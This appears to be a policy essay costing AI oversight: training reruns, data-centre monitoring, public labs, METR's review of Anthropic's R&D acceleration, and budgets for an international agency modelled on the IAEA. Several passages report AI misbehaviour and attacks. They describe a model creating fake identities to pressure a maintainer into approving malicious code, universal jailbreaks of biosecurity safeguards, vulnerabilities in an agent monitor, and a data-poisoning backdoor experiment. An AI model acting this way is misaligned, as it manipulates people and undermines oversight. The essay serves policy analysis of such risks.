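These proposals assume that a determined government is trying to cheat. A national regulator has an easier job because it can demand a lab's logs and prosecute people who falsify them. It might get most of the benefit from ordinary records, a few sensors and protected whistleblowers, without requiring new chips.

### The price of repeating a training run

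Repeating parts of a training run from the lab's saved copies of the model is the most expensive check, because it uses the same kind of chips the lab does. If the overseer repeats 1% of every run, its spending grows in proportion to the lab's, from $10 million for a $1 billion run to $100 million for a $10 billion run.

The overseer doesn't have to repeat a fixed percentage, however. Suppose it divides each run into segments that cost $100,000 to repeat, and picks 100 of them at random:

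| | $1 billion run | $10 billion run |
|---|---|---|
| Segments in the run | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Cost of repeating 1% of the run | $10 million | $100 million |
| Cost of repeating 100 segments | $10 million | $10 million |
| Chance that 100 segments expose lies about 5% of the run | 99.4% | 99.4% |
| Chance that 100 segments expose lies about 500 segments | 99.4% | 39% |

If the overseer repeats the same number of segments, each the same size as before, the check still costs $10 million. By the sampling formula, it is just as likely to catch a lie in the larger run if the lab has lied about the same share of it. But if the lab needs only 500 segments to train in a hidden ability, whatever the size of the run, the overseer has to repeat 1,000 segments of the larger run to have the same chance of finding one, which brings the cost back to $100 million.

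To keep the segments the same size, the lab would also have to save ten times as many copies of the model. If it still saved only 10,000, each segment of the larger run would cost $1 million, and repeating 100 of them would cost $100 million. For a two-terabyte model, 100,000 copies fill 200,000 terabytes. Storing them at $20 per terabyte per month would cost $4 million a month, and the extra data needed to resume training could multiply that several times. Continuous monitoring reduces the storage needed because the overseer can choose its segments every week, after which the lab can delete most of the other copies. But no segment can be shorter than one training step, and steps usually cost more in larger models, so the cost of a segment can't stay fixed forever.

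The difference between the two rules is largest for an overseer that checks everything a lab does. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expenses ran at nearly $18 billion a year in the first half of 2026. Repeating 1% of that work would cost about $180 million a year for this one lab, more than twice AISI's planned annual budget. Repeating 1% of the work of all the world's AI chips would take the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s, or $15 billion at $30,000 each. Few governments would pay for that. They could afford a fixed number of checks on the largest runs, which probably carry most of the danger.

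Repeating randomly chosen segments of a training run can miss some kinds of cheating. A lab could join records from several different runs and present them as one. Only the few segments at the joins would look wrong, and a random sample would probably miss them. Baker and colleagues suggest testing every segment instead, for example by checking whether the model remembers the data it has supposedly just trained on. The total computation needed for these tests rises with the length of the run, but each test takes far less than repeating a segment. Researchers have tried them in only a few experiments so far.

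### Who pays for the devices and who reads the data

Labs can easily afford the devices. If the sensors and taps for an eight-chip server cost $1,000, a data centre with 100,000 chips would spend $12.5 million on them, compared with about $3 billion on the chips. The total grows with the number of servers, but so does the operator's ability to pay. Power stations buy their own chimney monitors, and brokers and exchanges pay for the audit trail's computers.

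A lab that pays for a monitor shouldn't control it. The overseer has to approve the design, seal each device and be able to open a random sample to check for tampering. A levy on labs could also pay for rerunning segments of training, as long as the overseer picks the segments and runs the computers. Gujarat's reformed audits worked on the same principle.

Analysis is harder to hand over, because it includes deciding whether the lab is telling the truth. The workload can also grow quickly. If a data centre runs 100,000 jobs a day and the monitoring software wrongly flags one in a thousand, analysts will get 100 false alarms a day. At four hours each, these would keep 50 people busy. If the number of jobs tripled, the overseer would need 150 people, unless the software improved enough to flag only one honest job in three thousand. The overseer could raise the threshold for an alarm to save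 staff, but it would then miss more real violations.

AI models could do much of the first reading. Baker and colleagues suggest using one to look for suspicious features in a lab's code and data, which would replace some of the salaries with computing costs. The overseer would have to be sure that the model had no hidden loyalty or blind spot, and the best model might come from a lab under investigation. People would still have to handle the hardest cases. A levy could cover their pay, but the overseer would have to recruit them from the small group of specialists who can tell an unusual experiment from a disguised training run.

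## Whether outsiders can find unknown risks without frontier-scale spending

People who do independent frontier research often don't know in advance what they are looking for, unlike specialists who hunt for disguised training runs. A public body can build and study its own frontier models, recheck a lab's analysis with independent tools, or study the labs' models and records with the labs' permission. The most expensive of these options costs tens of thousands of times as much as the cheapest.

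### Building a public frontier laboratory

The best-known plan for a public frontier lab takes its name from CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva that European governments fund together. Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, in *CERN for AI*, put the cost of a European equivalent at €31.5 billion over three years:

| Item | Cost over three years |
|---|---|
| 200,000 Nvidia GB200 "superchips" | €13 billion |
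| Connections between the chips | €5 billion |
| Buildings, cooling and power equipment | €6.5 billion |
| 3,000 staff | €4.5 billion |
| Energy | €1.5 billion |
| Other operations | €1 billion |

The staff budget averages €500,000 a year per person, several times the top salary the EU AI Office has advertised. Staff alone would cost about twenty times AISI's planned annual budget. The same think tank, the International Center for Future Generations, kept its estimate at €30 billion to €35 billion in its 2025 blueprint, *Building CERN for AI*. This is about a third of the seven-year budget of the EU's main research fund.

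Anthropic would spend €31.5 billion in about six months at its third-quarter rate. The plan's chips would have the computing power of roughly 900,000 H100s, a little under 2% of the world's AI chip capacity at the end of 2026. If the world's capacity keeps more than tripling each year, the lab's share will fall to about 0.5% a year later. The chips last about four years, so the governments would soon have to replace them. A public lab's costs would rise with the computing power needed to stay at the frontier, and falling chip prices would offset only part of that increase.

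A government might be able to do this much more cheaply, since most of Anthropic's 2026 models took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. At $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10^26 operations costs about $140 million, less than 1% of what Anthropic spends on compute in a year. The International Center for Future Generations also points to DeepSeek, a Chinese company with relatively few resources, as evidence that the richest developer doesn't always win.

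The final run is only part of the cost, however, because a lab first needs many experiments to work out what to run. Kaplan calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses a simple formula in which algorithmic progress speeds up in proportion to the square root of the product of labour and experimental compute. By that formula, a public lab with as many researchers as Anthropic and a hundredth of the experimental compute would make progress a tenth as fast, and quadrupling its staff would only double its speed. The formula assumes that labour and compute matter about equally, which could easily be wrong, but a lab that can't test its ideas will fall behind under any reasonable formula.

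A public lab that falls behind industry can still do useful safety research. Its staff could examine a model at every stage of training without asking a company's permission, and Juijn and colleagues want it to try approaches that private labs neglect. But a lab that is a year behind would give poor early warning, because it would mostly discover abilities that companies are already selling. It might also miss dangers from one company's training methods, such as the flawed reinforcement learning environments that contributed to incidents at Anthropic. If the lab did reach the frontier, it would add another organisation to the race to build powerful AI.

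In 2023, a US federal task force recommended spending $2.6 billion over six years on a National AI Research Resource, which would give researchers computing power, data and software. The National Science Foundation began a pilot in January 2024, relying heavily on machines and services that other agencies and companies contributed. The full $2.6 billion would equal two weeks of Anthropic's spending, and hundreds of projects would share it. It could pay for many experiments on small models, but it was never meant to produce a frontier model.

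### Rechecking a firm's analysis

Nuclear regulators do research without building power stations. When a company designs a reactor, it has to show that the metal tubes around the fuel will stay below about 1,200°C if a coolant pipe breaks. Its engineers calculate this with their own software. Staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can model the plant separately in a program called TRACE, which simulates how water and steam carry heat away, and compare the answers. They have another program, MELCOR, for accidents in which the fuel melts. If the results disagree, the NRC can ask the company to explain the difference.

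This is confirmatory research. It goes further than reading a submission, because a reviewer who only follows the company's calculation may accept an assumption that an independent model would expose. It is also quite cheap, taking roughly a tenth of the NRC's annual budget of a little under $1 billion. About thirty countries share programs such as TRACE and contribute money or test results in return. When the NRC needed experiments on a new Westinghouse design in the 1990s, it helped pay for tests at an existing Japanese facility instead of building its own. The cost depends on how many new designs and physical effects the staff have to model, so fifty reactors of the same design need hardly more research than one.

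Researchers have found an important risk mostly through analysis. In the early 1970s, American regulators concentrated on the sudden rupture of a large coolant pipe. The Reactor Safety Study, which Norman Rasmussen of MIT directed for the government, traced thousands of possible chains of failures and estimated the probability of each. It took about 70 person-years and $4 million. Rasmussen's team concluded in 1975 that small leaks and operator errors contributed more to the danger than large pipe ruptures. Four years later, when the regulator had done too little with this finding, a valve at Three Mile Island stuck open, operators misunderstood what was happening, and part of the reactor core melted.

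Reactor engineers know the physics well enough to write an independent simulation, but nobody can calculate from an AI model's design what it will do. Independent checks on AI therefore need data from the lab, or the model itself.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The fullest example of such a check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a non-profit that tests frontier models and depends on donations, including about $17 million in 2024 from the Audacious Project, a group of philanthropists. METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up AI development at Anthropic.

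Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff worked on the estimate from 12 August to 29 October, with a combined effort equal to about two and a half people working full time. If each person cost $500,000 a year, labour came to about $270,000, which Anthropic spends every two minutes. METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of its models, mostly for analysing data.

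Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, measurements from training, figures on compute and staffing, and forecasts for a future model. METR also interviewed about fifteen employees. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that one of the most useful facts was the date each model became available inside the company. With those dates, METR could put unreleased models on the same timeline as released ones. METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models, and Anthropic could refuse individual requests for information.

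Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4.

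METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed, on weaker evidence, that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though other factors probably mattered a lot in late 2025. In informal polls, staff said the best internal model made them about twelve times faster at their own work, but METR treated this as very loose evidence. A researcher who sets up ten experiments in a day may still have to wait weeks for the chips to run them.

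Access to internal models made a difference. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at released models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at the old rate. The internal models make that much harder to believe. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who follows the subject closely, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

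Outsiders had tried to estimate from published figures how much faster researchers were working. In July, METR (2026) started from Anthropic's statement that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time and the new code is as good as the old, a standard economic model implies that the researcher's output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, reasoned backwards from its published conclusion. If overall progress has doubled in speed without extra growth in compute, algorithmic progress must have sped up by a factor of more than two, and researchers by roughly the square of that factor, which Cotra puts at perhaps tenfold. The two estimates refer to slightly different things, but the gap between them suggests how much they depend on assumptions when the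 data are missing.

Anthropic had the right to remove anything non-public from METR's report, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. This included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of the bottlenecks that might slow research down. Anthropic's reason was that the information "could accelerate other AI developers". This is plausible, since a list of what makes research faster would help any rival, but the removal leaves the public relying on METR's judgment. Midway through the project, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and capabilities.

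More money would not have removed two problems that METR disclosed. It admits that criticising redactions might cost it access in future. One team member had also discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, and a colleague had reviewed this person's work.

### The August risk report

During the same project, METR checked Anthropic's public August report on the risks of automated research. According to Brinsa, Anthropic called the speed-up significant in that version but put it below a factor of two. METR also read the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the overall speed-up could plausibly have exceeded two.

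METR's own calculation from the figures in the private report found that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In AI, this is about as close as anyone has come to running TRACE alongside a company's own software. The calculation required a private document and someone who understood it, but almost no compute.

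The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the earlier rate of progress, if AI is plausibly the cause. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed with the company that the models it had in July posed a low risk of catastrophe. They also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold, so the August report had understated the acceleration. On 10 November, five days after METR published the review, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

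METR (2026) had already found in May that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with a small sample and badly framed questions. METR could identify weak reasoning from the report and its supporting material, but it needed months of access to internal data to produce a better estimate.

### What small teams have found

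By December 2025, AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. Universal jailbreaks are techniques that get a model to answer a wide range of forbidden questions. AISI's experts needed ten minutes to get past the safeguards on biological weapons in one model, and more than seven hours in another released six months later. Seven hours of an expert's time is still cheap, so the main requirements were skill and permission to attack the model before its release.

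Tests can also reveal problems that nobody set out to look for. During an AISI test, Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code, according to Anthropic's account in Bot Mutiny. AISI says its investigations have found no evidence of real-world harm. Bot Mutiny also reports that METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent three weeks inside OpenAI and found vulnerabilities in the system that monitors its internal AI agents. OpenAI says it has patched the vulnerabilities that affected the live system, but METR has not verified this.

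Some discoveries require training models, but not necessarily large ones. In October 2025, AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute published an experiment on "poisoning", in which an attacker plants documents in a model's training data. The team trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, using planted documents meant to make each model produce gibberish whenever it was given a particular phrase. About 250 documents were enough at every size, although the largest models were trained on over twenty times as much text as the smallest. Many researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the training data, which would make larger models harder to poison.

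Training a model takes about six operations per parameter per token, so a model with 13 billion parameters trained on 260 billion tokens requires about 2 × 10^22 operations. That is 14,000 chip-hours, or $28,000 at $2 per chip-hour. Training all 72 models would cost roughly $350,000. Isambard-AI, the British public supercomputer that AISI can use, has about 5,400 suitable chips and could train them all in a day and a half. Public compute on this scale is therefore enough to discover a general weakness in how models learn, though far too little to build a rival to Claude.

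### Where access stops replacing money

Outsiders can discover a serious problem on a small budget. In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University used a grant of well under $100,000 to fit portable instruments to three diesel cars and drive them around California. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides on the road, although it had passed official laboratory tests. The company later admitted that it had installed software to cheat the tests, and the scandal has cost it more than $30 billion. The researchers needed neither Volkswagen's permission nor its budget, because anyone could rent the car and it was already exceeding the limit on the road.

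A small AI overseer is in a similar position when a model already has a dangerous ability and the overseer's testers can use the model. It is worse off when the model is still inside the lab. So far, labs have often agreed to give outside testers access. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. But a lab under commercial pressure can change its mind, as Anthropic did about the compute check. Mowshowitz supports a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and thinks Congress should see METR's full report. A public inspector with a duty of confidentiality could also read what rivals must not see, as bank supervisors do. A subpoena or an inspector would cost much less than a research programme.

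Money matters more when a danger appears only in large experiments. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, discusses improvements whose benefit grows with the amount of training compute. In an illustration with invented numbers, one technique makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations and 4 times as efficient at 10^25. A public researcher who tried it at the smaller scale would probably ignore it. Some dangerous behaviours might be just as hard to see in small models. At the same $2 per chip-hour, the price rises steeply:

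| Size of the training run | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| 10^20 operations | $140 |
| 10^22 operations | $14,000 |
| 10^25 operations | $14 million |
| 10^26 operations | $140 million |

The poisoning experiment included nine models of the largest size. Training nine models with 10^25 operations each to test whether 250 documents are still enough would cost about $125 million, more than AISI's planned annual budget. An overseer could instead ask a lab to include harmless test documents in a training run it has already planned. This would cost the overseer almost nothing, but the lab would have to agree to use the documents to train a model it hopes to sell.

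Running a finished model can become expensive too. Tillman (2026) argues in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* that some models keep improving as they get more compute for a task, well beyond the most they ever used per task in training. This makes tests for dangerous abilities much harder, because a model that fails with $100 of compute might succeed with $100,000. If AISI tries each of 200 tasks ten times, the test costs $200,000 at $100 per attempt and $200 million at $100,000 per attempt. AISI could make twenty attempts at the higher price for $2 million and estimate the rest from the trend, but that would fail if an ability appeared suddenly. Labs have less need to economise in this way. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's rough estimate that labs run their models with 10,000 times as much compute as ordinary users do.

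The hardest task for an overseer without a lab's resources is predicting what the next model will be able to do. Labs forecast this from their own smaller runs. Kaplan says pretraining loss, for example, can help predict how strong a model will be after pretraining. Access to a lab's forecasts can also replace some of this work. METR saw Anthropic's forecasts for a future model, although it couldn't publish the details. A law could require every lab to file its forecasts before a large training run. A few analysts working for the overseer could then compare the forecasts with the results, and after several models they would know which labs tend to guess too low.

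A forecast of benchmark scores wouldn't reveal a kind of behaviour that nobody has thought to measure. Testers could look for such behaviour in copies of the model saved during training, which would give them weeks of warning instead of days. To get a year's warning, someone would have to train a comparable model a year before the labs do, and a government could do that only by outspending them.

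## Sizing an international AI agency function by function

The cost of an international AI agency depends mainly on which functions its members give it. Curl estimated this cost from the budgets of other international bodies. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimated the cost of CAISI from a list of CAISI's tasks.

### Ranges and task lists

Curl took the budgets of 20 international organisations, sorted them by function, and estimated what an AI organisation with the same job would cost per year:

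| Function | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| Building scientific consensus | $5–50 million |
| Political coordination | $50–500 million |
| Enforcing standards | $50–500 million |
| Managing systemic risks and responding to crises | $100 million–$1 billion |
| Joint research | $1–10 billion |
| Sharing AI's benefits | $1–10 billion |

The top of each range is ten times the bottom, so the ranges are only a rough guide. An organisation's budget is also what its members agreed to pay, which may be less than the work needs. It leaves out free help, such as the experts whom governments lend to ICAO or the tips that intelligence agencies give the IAEA. Curl's ranges also aren't tied to anything that drives costs, so nobody can use them to work out how costs would change if the number of data centres doubled.

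Curl calls the budgets imperfect proxies and warns that money is often not the main obstacle. A well-funded body that enforces AI standards may still fail if governments won't give it authority. Curl also doubts that public research could match the private sector's computing power, and suggests a more modest aim. The Allen Institute for AI, for example, produces cutting-edge research while spending only $30 million a year on compute.

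IFP estimated how many people CAISI would need for each job that the US government's AI Action Plan gives it. CAISI had about $15 million for the 2026 financial year. IFP estimated that a limited version that ran basic evaluations and wrote baseline standards would need $26 million a year, and one equipped to do everything in the plan would need $84 million.

Four areas of work account for $52 million of the $84 million: $24.6 million for developing evaluations and standards, $13.7 million for running evaluations and following AI progress, $10.2 million for sharing the findings with industry and other countries, and $3.5 million for bringing AI experts into government. The remaining $32 million covers managers, support staff, overheads, outside contracts and compute.

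IFP assumed a salary of $195,200 and multiplied it by 1.8 to cover other employment costs. This gives about $350,000 per post, so $52 million pays for about 150 people. Compute is 8% of the cost of staff and overheads, or about $5.7 million a year. Anthropic spent that much on compute and infrastructure every three hours in the first half of 2026.

A costing built from a task list omits any task not on the list. IFP's estimate includes no inspectors because CAISI has none. Budgeting compute as a percentage of payroll is also risky, because the compute needed to test a model depends on the model, not the testers' salaries. IFP expects evaluations to go many years without major updates, which seems optimistic when models keep advancing beyond what existing tests can measure.

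IFP also compared its staffing estimates with existing organisations such as AISI, so the estimates partly reflect what other governments have chosen to spend, which can be a poor guide to need. IFP calculates that if the United States spent the same share of its government budget on testing AI as Britain does, CAISI would get $850 million a year. That is ten times what IFP thinks CAISI's tasks require.

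### A budget with one driver per line

Suppose an international agency oversees frontier AI worldwide. Pricing each function separately gives the following budget, with €1 worth $1.10:

| Function | Driver and yearly amount | Unit cost | Yearly cost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core office | 60 posts, whatever the workload | $350,000 | $21 million | Number assumed; cost per post from IFP |
| Rulemaking | 2 major revisions | $4.2 million | $8.4 million | Assumes 12 people for a year per revision; cost per post from IFP |
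| Standard-setting | 10 standards kept up to date | $1.75 million | $17.5 million | Assumes 5 paid experts per standard; cost per post from IFP |
| Review | 40 submissions | $2 million | $80 million | Assumes 3 person-years at IFP's cost, plus $950,000 of compute |
| Research on the labs' models | 30 investigations | $1 million | $30 million | Assumed, with METR's study at Anthropic as a guide |
| Inspection: visits | 2,300 visits to 1,000 sites | $60,000 | $138 million | Number of sites assumed; visits per site and unit cost from the IAEA |
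| Inspection: chips | 14,500 checks | $500 | $7 million | Number from the update of Baker's estimate; unit cost assumed |
| Monitoring: resident inspectors | 50 largest sites | $1.2 million | $60 million | Number of sites assumed; unit cost from the NRC |
| Monitoring: analysts | 5 at each of the 50 sites | $350,000 | $87.5 million | Number assumed; cost per post from IFP |
| Monitoring: repeated training | 100 segments of each of 20 runs | $100,000 | $200 million | Assumed |
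| Own frontier laboratory | Computing power needed to stay at the frontier | – | $11.55 billion | Juijn and colleagues' €31.5 billion over three years |

The standards budget includes pay for experts because the labs are unlikely to lend theirs for months at a time. Compute makes up half the cost of a review, a much larger share than in IFP's costing. Even so, the $2 million budgeted per submission is a quarter of what each of AISI's tests would have cost if AISI had spent its whole budget on testing. The budget for each research investigation is generous compared with the roughly $270,000 of labour that METR's study took, but some investigations would involve training small models.

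The IAEA's cost per visit already includes laboratories, instruments and some counting of items, so adding a separate line for chip checks slightly overstates the total. The monitoring lines leave out the sensors and other devices in the data centres because the estimate assumes the AI labs would pay for them.

Four possible designs use different parts of this budget. A rules agency has only the core office, rulemaking and standard-setting. An inspection agency adds review, inspection and research on the labs' models. A monitoring agency also watches the 50 largest sites continuously. A laboratory agency does all this and builds its own frontier models.

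| Design | Yearly cost | Share of the $828 billion that the largest technology firms plan to invest in 2026 | Share of Anthropic's and OpenAI's costs, about $164 billion a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules agency | $47 million | 0.006% | 0.03% |
| Inspection agency | $302 million | 0.04% | 0.2% |
| Monitoring agency | $650 million | 0.08% | 0.4% |
| Laboratory agency | $12.2 billion | 1.5% | 7.4% |

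The labs' costs are third-quarter figures multiplied by four. They are probably the better comparison, because the $828 billion includes warehouses and rockets.

The rules agency costs slightly less than the bottom of Curl's range for political coordination, and the inspection agency is well inside the range for enforcing standards. The laboratory agency costs more than the top of the range for joint research and nearly nineteen times as much as the monitoring agency, so whether to build a laboratory affects the total far more than any other choice.

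### If industry spends ten times as much

Industry spending could rise tenfold without any new data centres. The same firms could replace their chips with ones that are ten times as powerful and cost ten times as much, then train larger models in the same data centres without releasing models more often. Or they could buy ten times as many of today's chips and put them in ten times as many data centres. In both cases, the world's AI computing power rises tenfold and the price per unit of computing stays the same.

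| In millions of dollars | Today | Same sites | Ten times as many sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip checks | 7 | 73 | 73 |
| Inspection visits | 138 | 138 | 1,380 |
| Resident inspectors and analysts | 148 | 148 | 1,475 |
| Own frontier laboratory | 11,550 | 100,650 | 100,650 |
| All other lines | 357 | 357 | 357 |
| **Rules agency** | 47 | 47 | 47 |
| **Inspection agency** | 302 | 367 | 1,609 |
| **Monitoring agency** | 650 | 715 | 3,284 |
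| **Laboratory agency** | 12,200 | 101,365 | 103,934 |

The monitoring agency needs only 10% more money if the number of sites stays the same, but five times as much if there are ten times as many sites. Even then, its budget as a share of the largest technology firms' investment falls by half, to 0.04%, because the cost of rules, reviews and repeated training doesn't change.

Chip checks multiply in both cases because the number needed rises with the world's total computing power. The laboratory also has to grow in both cases to stay at the frontier. Its cost rises slightly less than tenfold because the calculation keeps its staff at 3,000.

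The figures for the same sites may be too low. If each site also runs ten times as many jobs, the monitoring software will raise ten times as many alarms, and the analysts will cost $875 million instead of $87.5 million. Bigger sites may also take more work to watch. Eisenbach and colleagues found that the supervision a bank needs grows roughly with the 0.6 power of its size, so a bank ten times larger needs about four times as much. If data centres are similar, resident inspectors and analysts together would cost about $590 million, and the monitoring agency would cost about $1.15 billion in total.

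The cost of repeating training stays at $200 million only because the number of segments is fixed. If each run costs $1 billion today, repeating 1% of every run would also cost $200 million now, but it would cost $2 billion after the tenfold rise. The founders of an agency could easily write the percentage into a treaty without noticing this difference.

More sites might also come with more labs and models. If submissions rose tenfold as well, reviewing them would cost $800 million. The agency could save some of that by spending less on minor updates to models it already knew.

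### The least certain inputs

Changing one assumption at a time shows which ones matter most. The monitoring agency costs $650 million before any of these changes:

| Change | New total |
|---|---|
| 500 large sites instead of 1,000 | $581 million |
| 1,400 large sites | $705 million |
| 180 submissions a year instead of 40 | $930 million |
| $1 million per post instead of $350,000 | $977 million |
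| A visit to every site every month | $1.2 billion |
| 50 analysts at each monitored site instead of 5 | $1.4 billion |
| $200 million of compute to test each submission | $8.6 billion |

The number of sites is uncertain but hardly affects today's total. The number of submissions matters more. Curl counts about 45 companies with the resources to build their own foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products depend on. If each made four submissions a year, the agency would have about 180 to review.

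Million-dollar posts would bring pay closer to what the labs offer. The increase applies only to the budget lines that use IFP's cost per post, so it leaves out inspectors, who would probably want more money too. Assumptions can also compound. If each monitored site needed 50 analysts and each analyst cost $1 million, the analysts alone would cost $2.5 billion.

Compute for testing is by far the greatest risk to the budget estimate. Fully testing one model would cost $200 million, enough for 2,000 attempts at test tasks with $100,000 of compute each. The agency could instead make only twenty attempts with each model, which would add about $80 million to its budget. It could also run the full tests only on the few most capable models, which would add about $2 billion if there were ten a year.

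The highest total in the table is only about 1% of the $828 billion. Governments could afford that, but it would exceed the budget of an agency that had planned for $650 million.

Chip checks would cost only $7 million a year at first, but that cost could grow faster than any other. If the number of checks needed rises tenfold each year, as it would on current trends in chips and algorithms, they would cost about $72 million a year at the end of 2027 and over $700 million at the end of 2028, more than the rest of the monitoring agency. No agency could keep increasing its staff at that rate. The agency would have to find a cheaper way to check chips or restrict the rule to training runs near the frontier.

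### The IAEA's frozen budget and unpaid dues

The monitoring agency would be about the size of the IAEA. The IAEA's regular budget for 2026 is €442.1 million (about $486 million), and its planned resources from all sources total €759 million (about $835 million). The larger figure includes €188 million of work for which the IAEA still had to find donors.

Nuclear verification gets 39% of the operating part of the IAEA's regular budget. The rest pays for administration, nuclear safety, and help for countries that want to use nuclear technology in areas such as medicine, farming and power. An AI agency might have to offer similar help, because a country without a frontier lab may see little reason to pay for inspections of labs in California. None of the four designs includes such help, and Curl's range for sharing AI's benefits starts at $1 billion a year.

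The IAEA's members have held its budget down for decades. In the 1980s, a group of large, mostly Western contributors began to insist that UN bodies' budgets rise no faster than inflation, according to Pearls and Irritations' *Funding crisis leaves UN nuclear watchdog begging for resources* (2026). This policy, "zero real growth", later gave way to "zero nominal growth", which doesn't let budgets rise even to match inflation.

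The IAEA's director general again proposed zero real growth for 2024 and 2025, despite rising demand and high energy prices. For 2026 and 2027, members agreed on zero nominal growth. The IAEA estimates that this cuts its budget by 3.8% a year, or €51 million over the two years, compared with a budget that kept up with prices. Ten years of such cuts would reduce the budget's purchasing power by almost a third.

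Even members who think the freeze is harmful have accepted it. In May 2026, the EU (2026) told the IAEA's budget committee that repeated zero nominal growth meant real cuts and couldn't continue without affecting the agency's work. It also pointed out that the agency is legally required to carry out safeguards, and that the amount of nuclear material and the number of facilities keep rising. It then supported the frozen budget "in the spirit of consensus".

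The agency's most urgent problem in 2026 was that members weren't paying even the frozen amount. At the end of 2024, they owed €48.8 million, or 11.5% of that year's dues, according to IAEA's *The Agency's Financial Statements for 2024* (2025). By November 2025, the director general was calling the cash shortage serious, as the EU (2025) noted at a board meeting. Unpaid dues for 2025 reached €124.2 million, nearly a third of the year's total, which the EU (2026) called unprecedented.

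In June 2026, Grossi told the IAEA's board that the agency could pay for its operations only until mid-August. More than half of the agency's members had not yet paid that year's dues, including some of the largest contributors, according to the EU's *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026). The United States and China together owe 45% of the annual budget, and Pearls and Irritations reports that both have increasingly paid late. The crisis continued into September.

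The IAEA had already faced this in September 2023, when members owed it more than €200 million and Grossi warned that in a month "we will run out of money" (World Nuclear News, *IAEA to run out of money within weeks, Grossi warns*). He could recall only one similar shortage, in 1995.

A small budget doesn't protect an inspectorate from members who don't pay. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which checks that countries have destroyed their chemical weapons, has the same problem as the IAEA, although its budget is only €83 million a year, about a seventh of the monitoring agency's. In November 2026, a quarter of that money was missing, largely because the United States had not paid in full. Deutsch (2026), in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*, reports that the organisation planned to pause operations in December and might have to suspend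 its work on banned munitions in Syria.

An AI agency would be especially vulnerable to members withholding funds, because the United States and China would probably be its largest contributors and also have the most to lose from its findings. If they owed 45% of the monitoring agency's budget and withheld it for a year, the agency would be about $290 million short.

A reserve could cover part of the gap. The IAEA's secretariat has proposed raising the agency's reserve to one twelfth of its regular budget, and the EU supports this. That would be about €37 million, enough to run the agency for a month but less than a third of what members owed for 2025. An AI agency would need a reserve more than five times as large, relative to its budget, to survive a year without its two largest contributors.

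The agency could also punish late payment sooner than the IAEA, whose members lose their vote only when they are more than two years behind. Curl suggests that an AI organisation could suspend access to benefits such as model evaluations or compute. This would work best on members that can't easily test models themselves, unlike the United States, which could ask CAISI to do it.

Voluntary donations are a poor substitute for dues. They provided about a third of the IAEA's revenue in 2024, but had fallen by 11% in a year. Donors can also choose what they pay for. Curl argues that an AI organisation should be able to carry out its core functions without any voluntary contributions, since it is likely to make decisions that upset its members. Over 75% of the World Health Organization's budget comes from voluntary contributions, and some observers believe it was slow to declare Covid-19 a global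 emergency because it feared losing China's.

### Whether to index the budget, and to what

An indexed budget rises automatically with some measure, so members don't have to agree on each increase. Indexing an AI agency's budget to industry spending, the obvious measure, would give the monitoring agency too much money in both tenfold cases. Its budget would rise to $6.5 billion, about nine times what it would need with the same sites and twice what it would need with ten times as many.

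If the number of sites stays the same, a frozen budget covers about 91% of what the agency needs, which is nearly as good as a perfect index. If the sites multiply, it covers only 20%. Nobody knows which will happen, so members would do better to index each budget line to whatever drives its cost.

The agency could charge $2 million to review each submission, or $12 million a year for a lab that submitted six models. Visits would cost about $138,000 a year per large site, and resident inspectors and analysts would cost about $3 million more at each of the 50 monitored sites. These amounts would be small for the owner of a $50 billion data centre. Budgets for the core office, rulemaking and standards would need to rise only as fast as staff pay. Wages for AI specialists would be a better guide than consumer prices, because those wages may rise much faster.

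The IAEA already separates its costs in a way that would make this easier. When it calculates members' dues, it divides the regular budget into a safeguards part, which is €172.4 million for 2026, and a part for everything else. Members could index the safeguards part to the number of facilities and leave the rest frozen.

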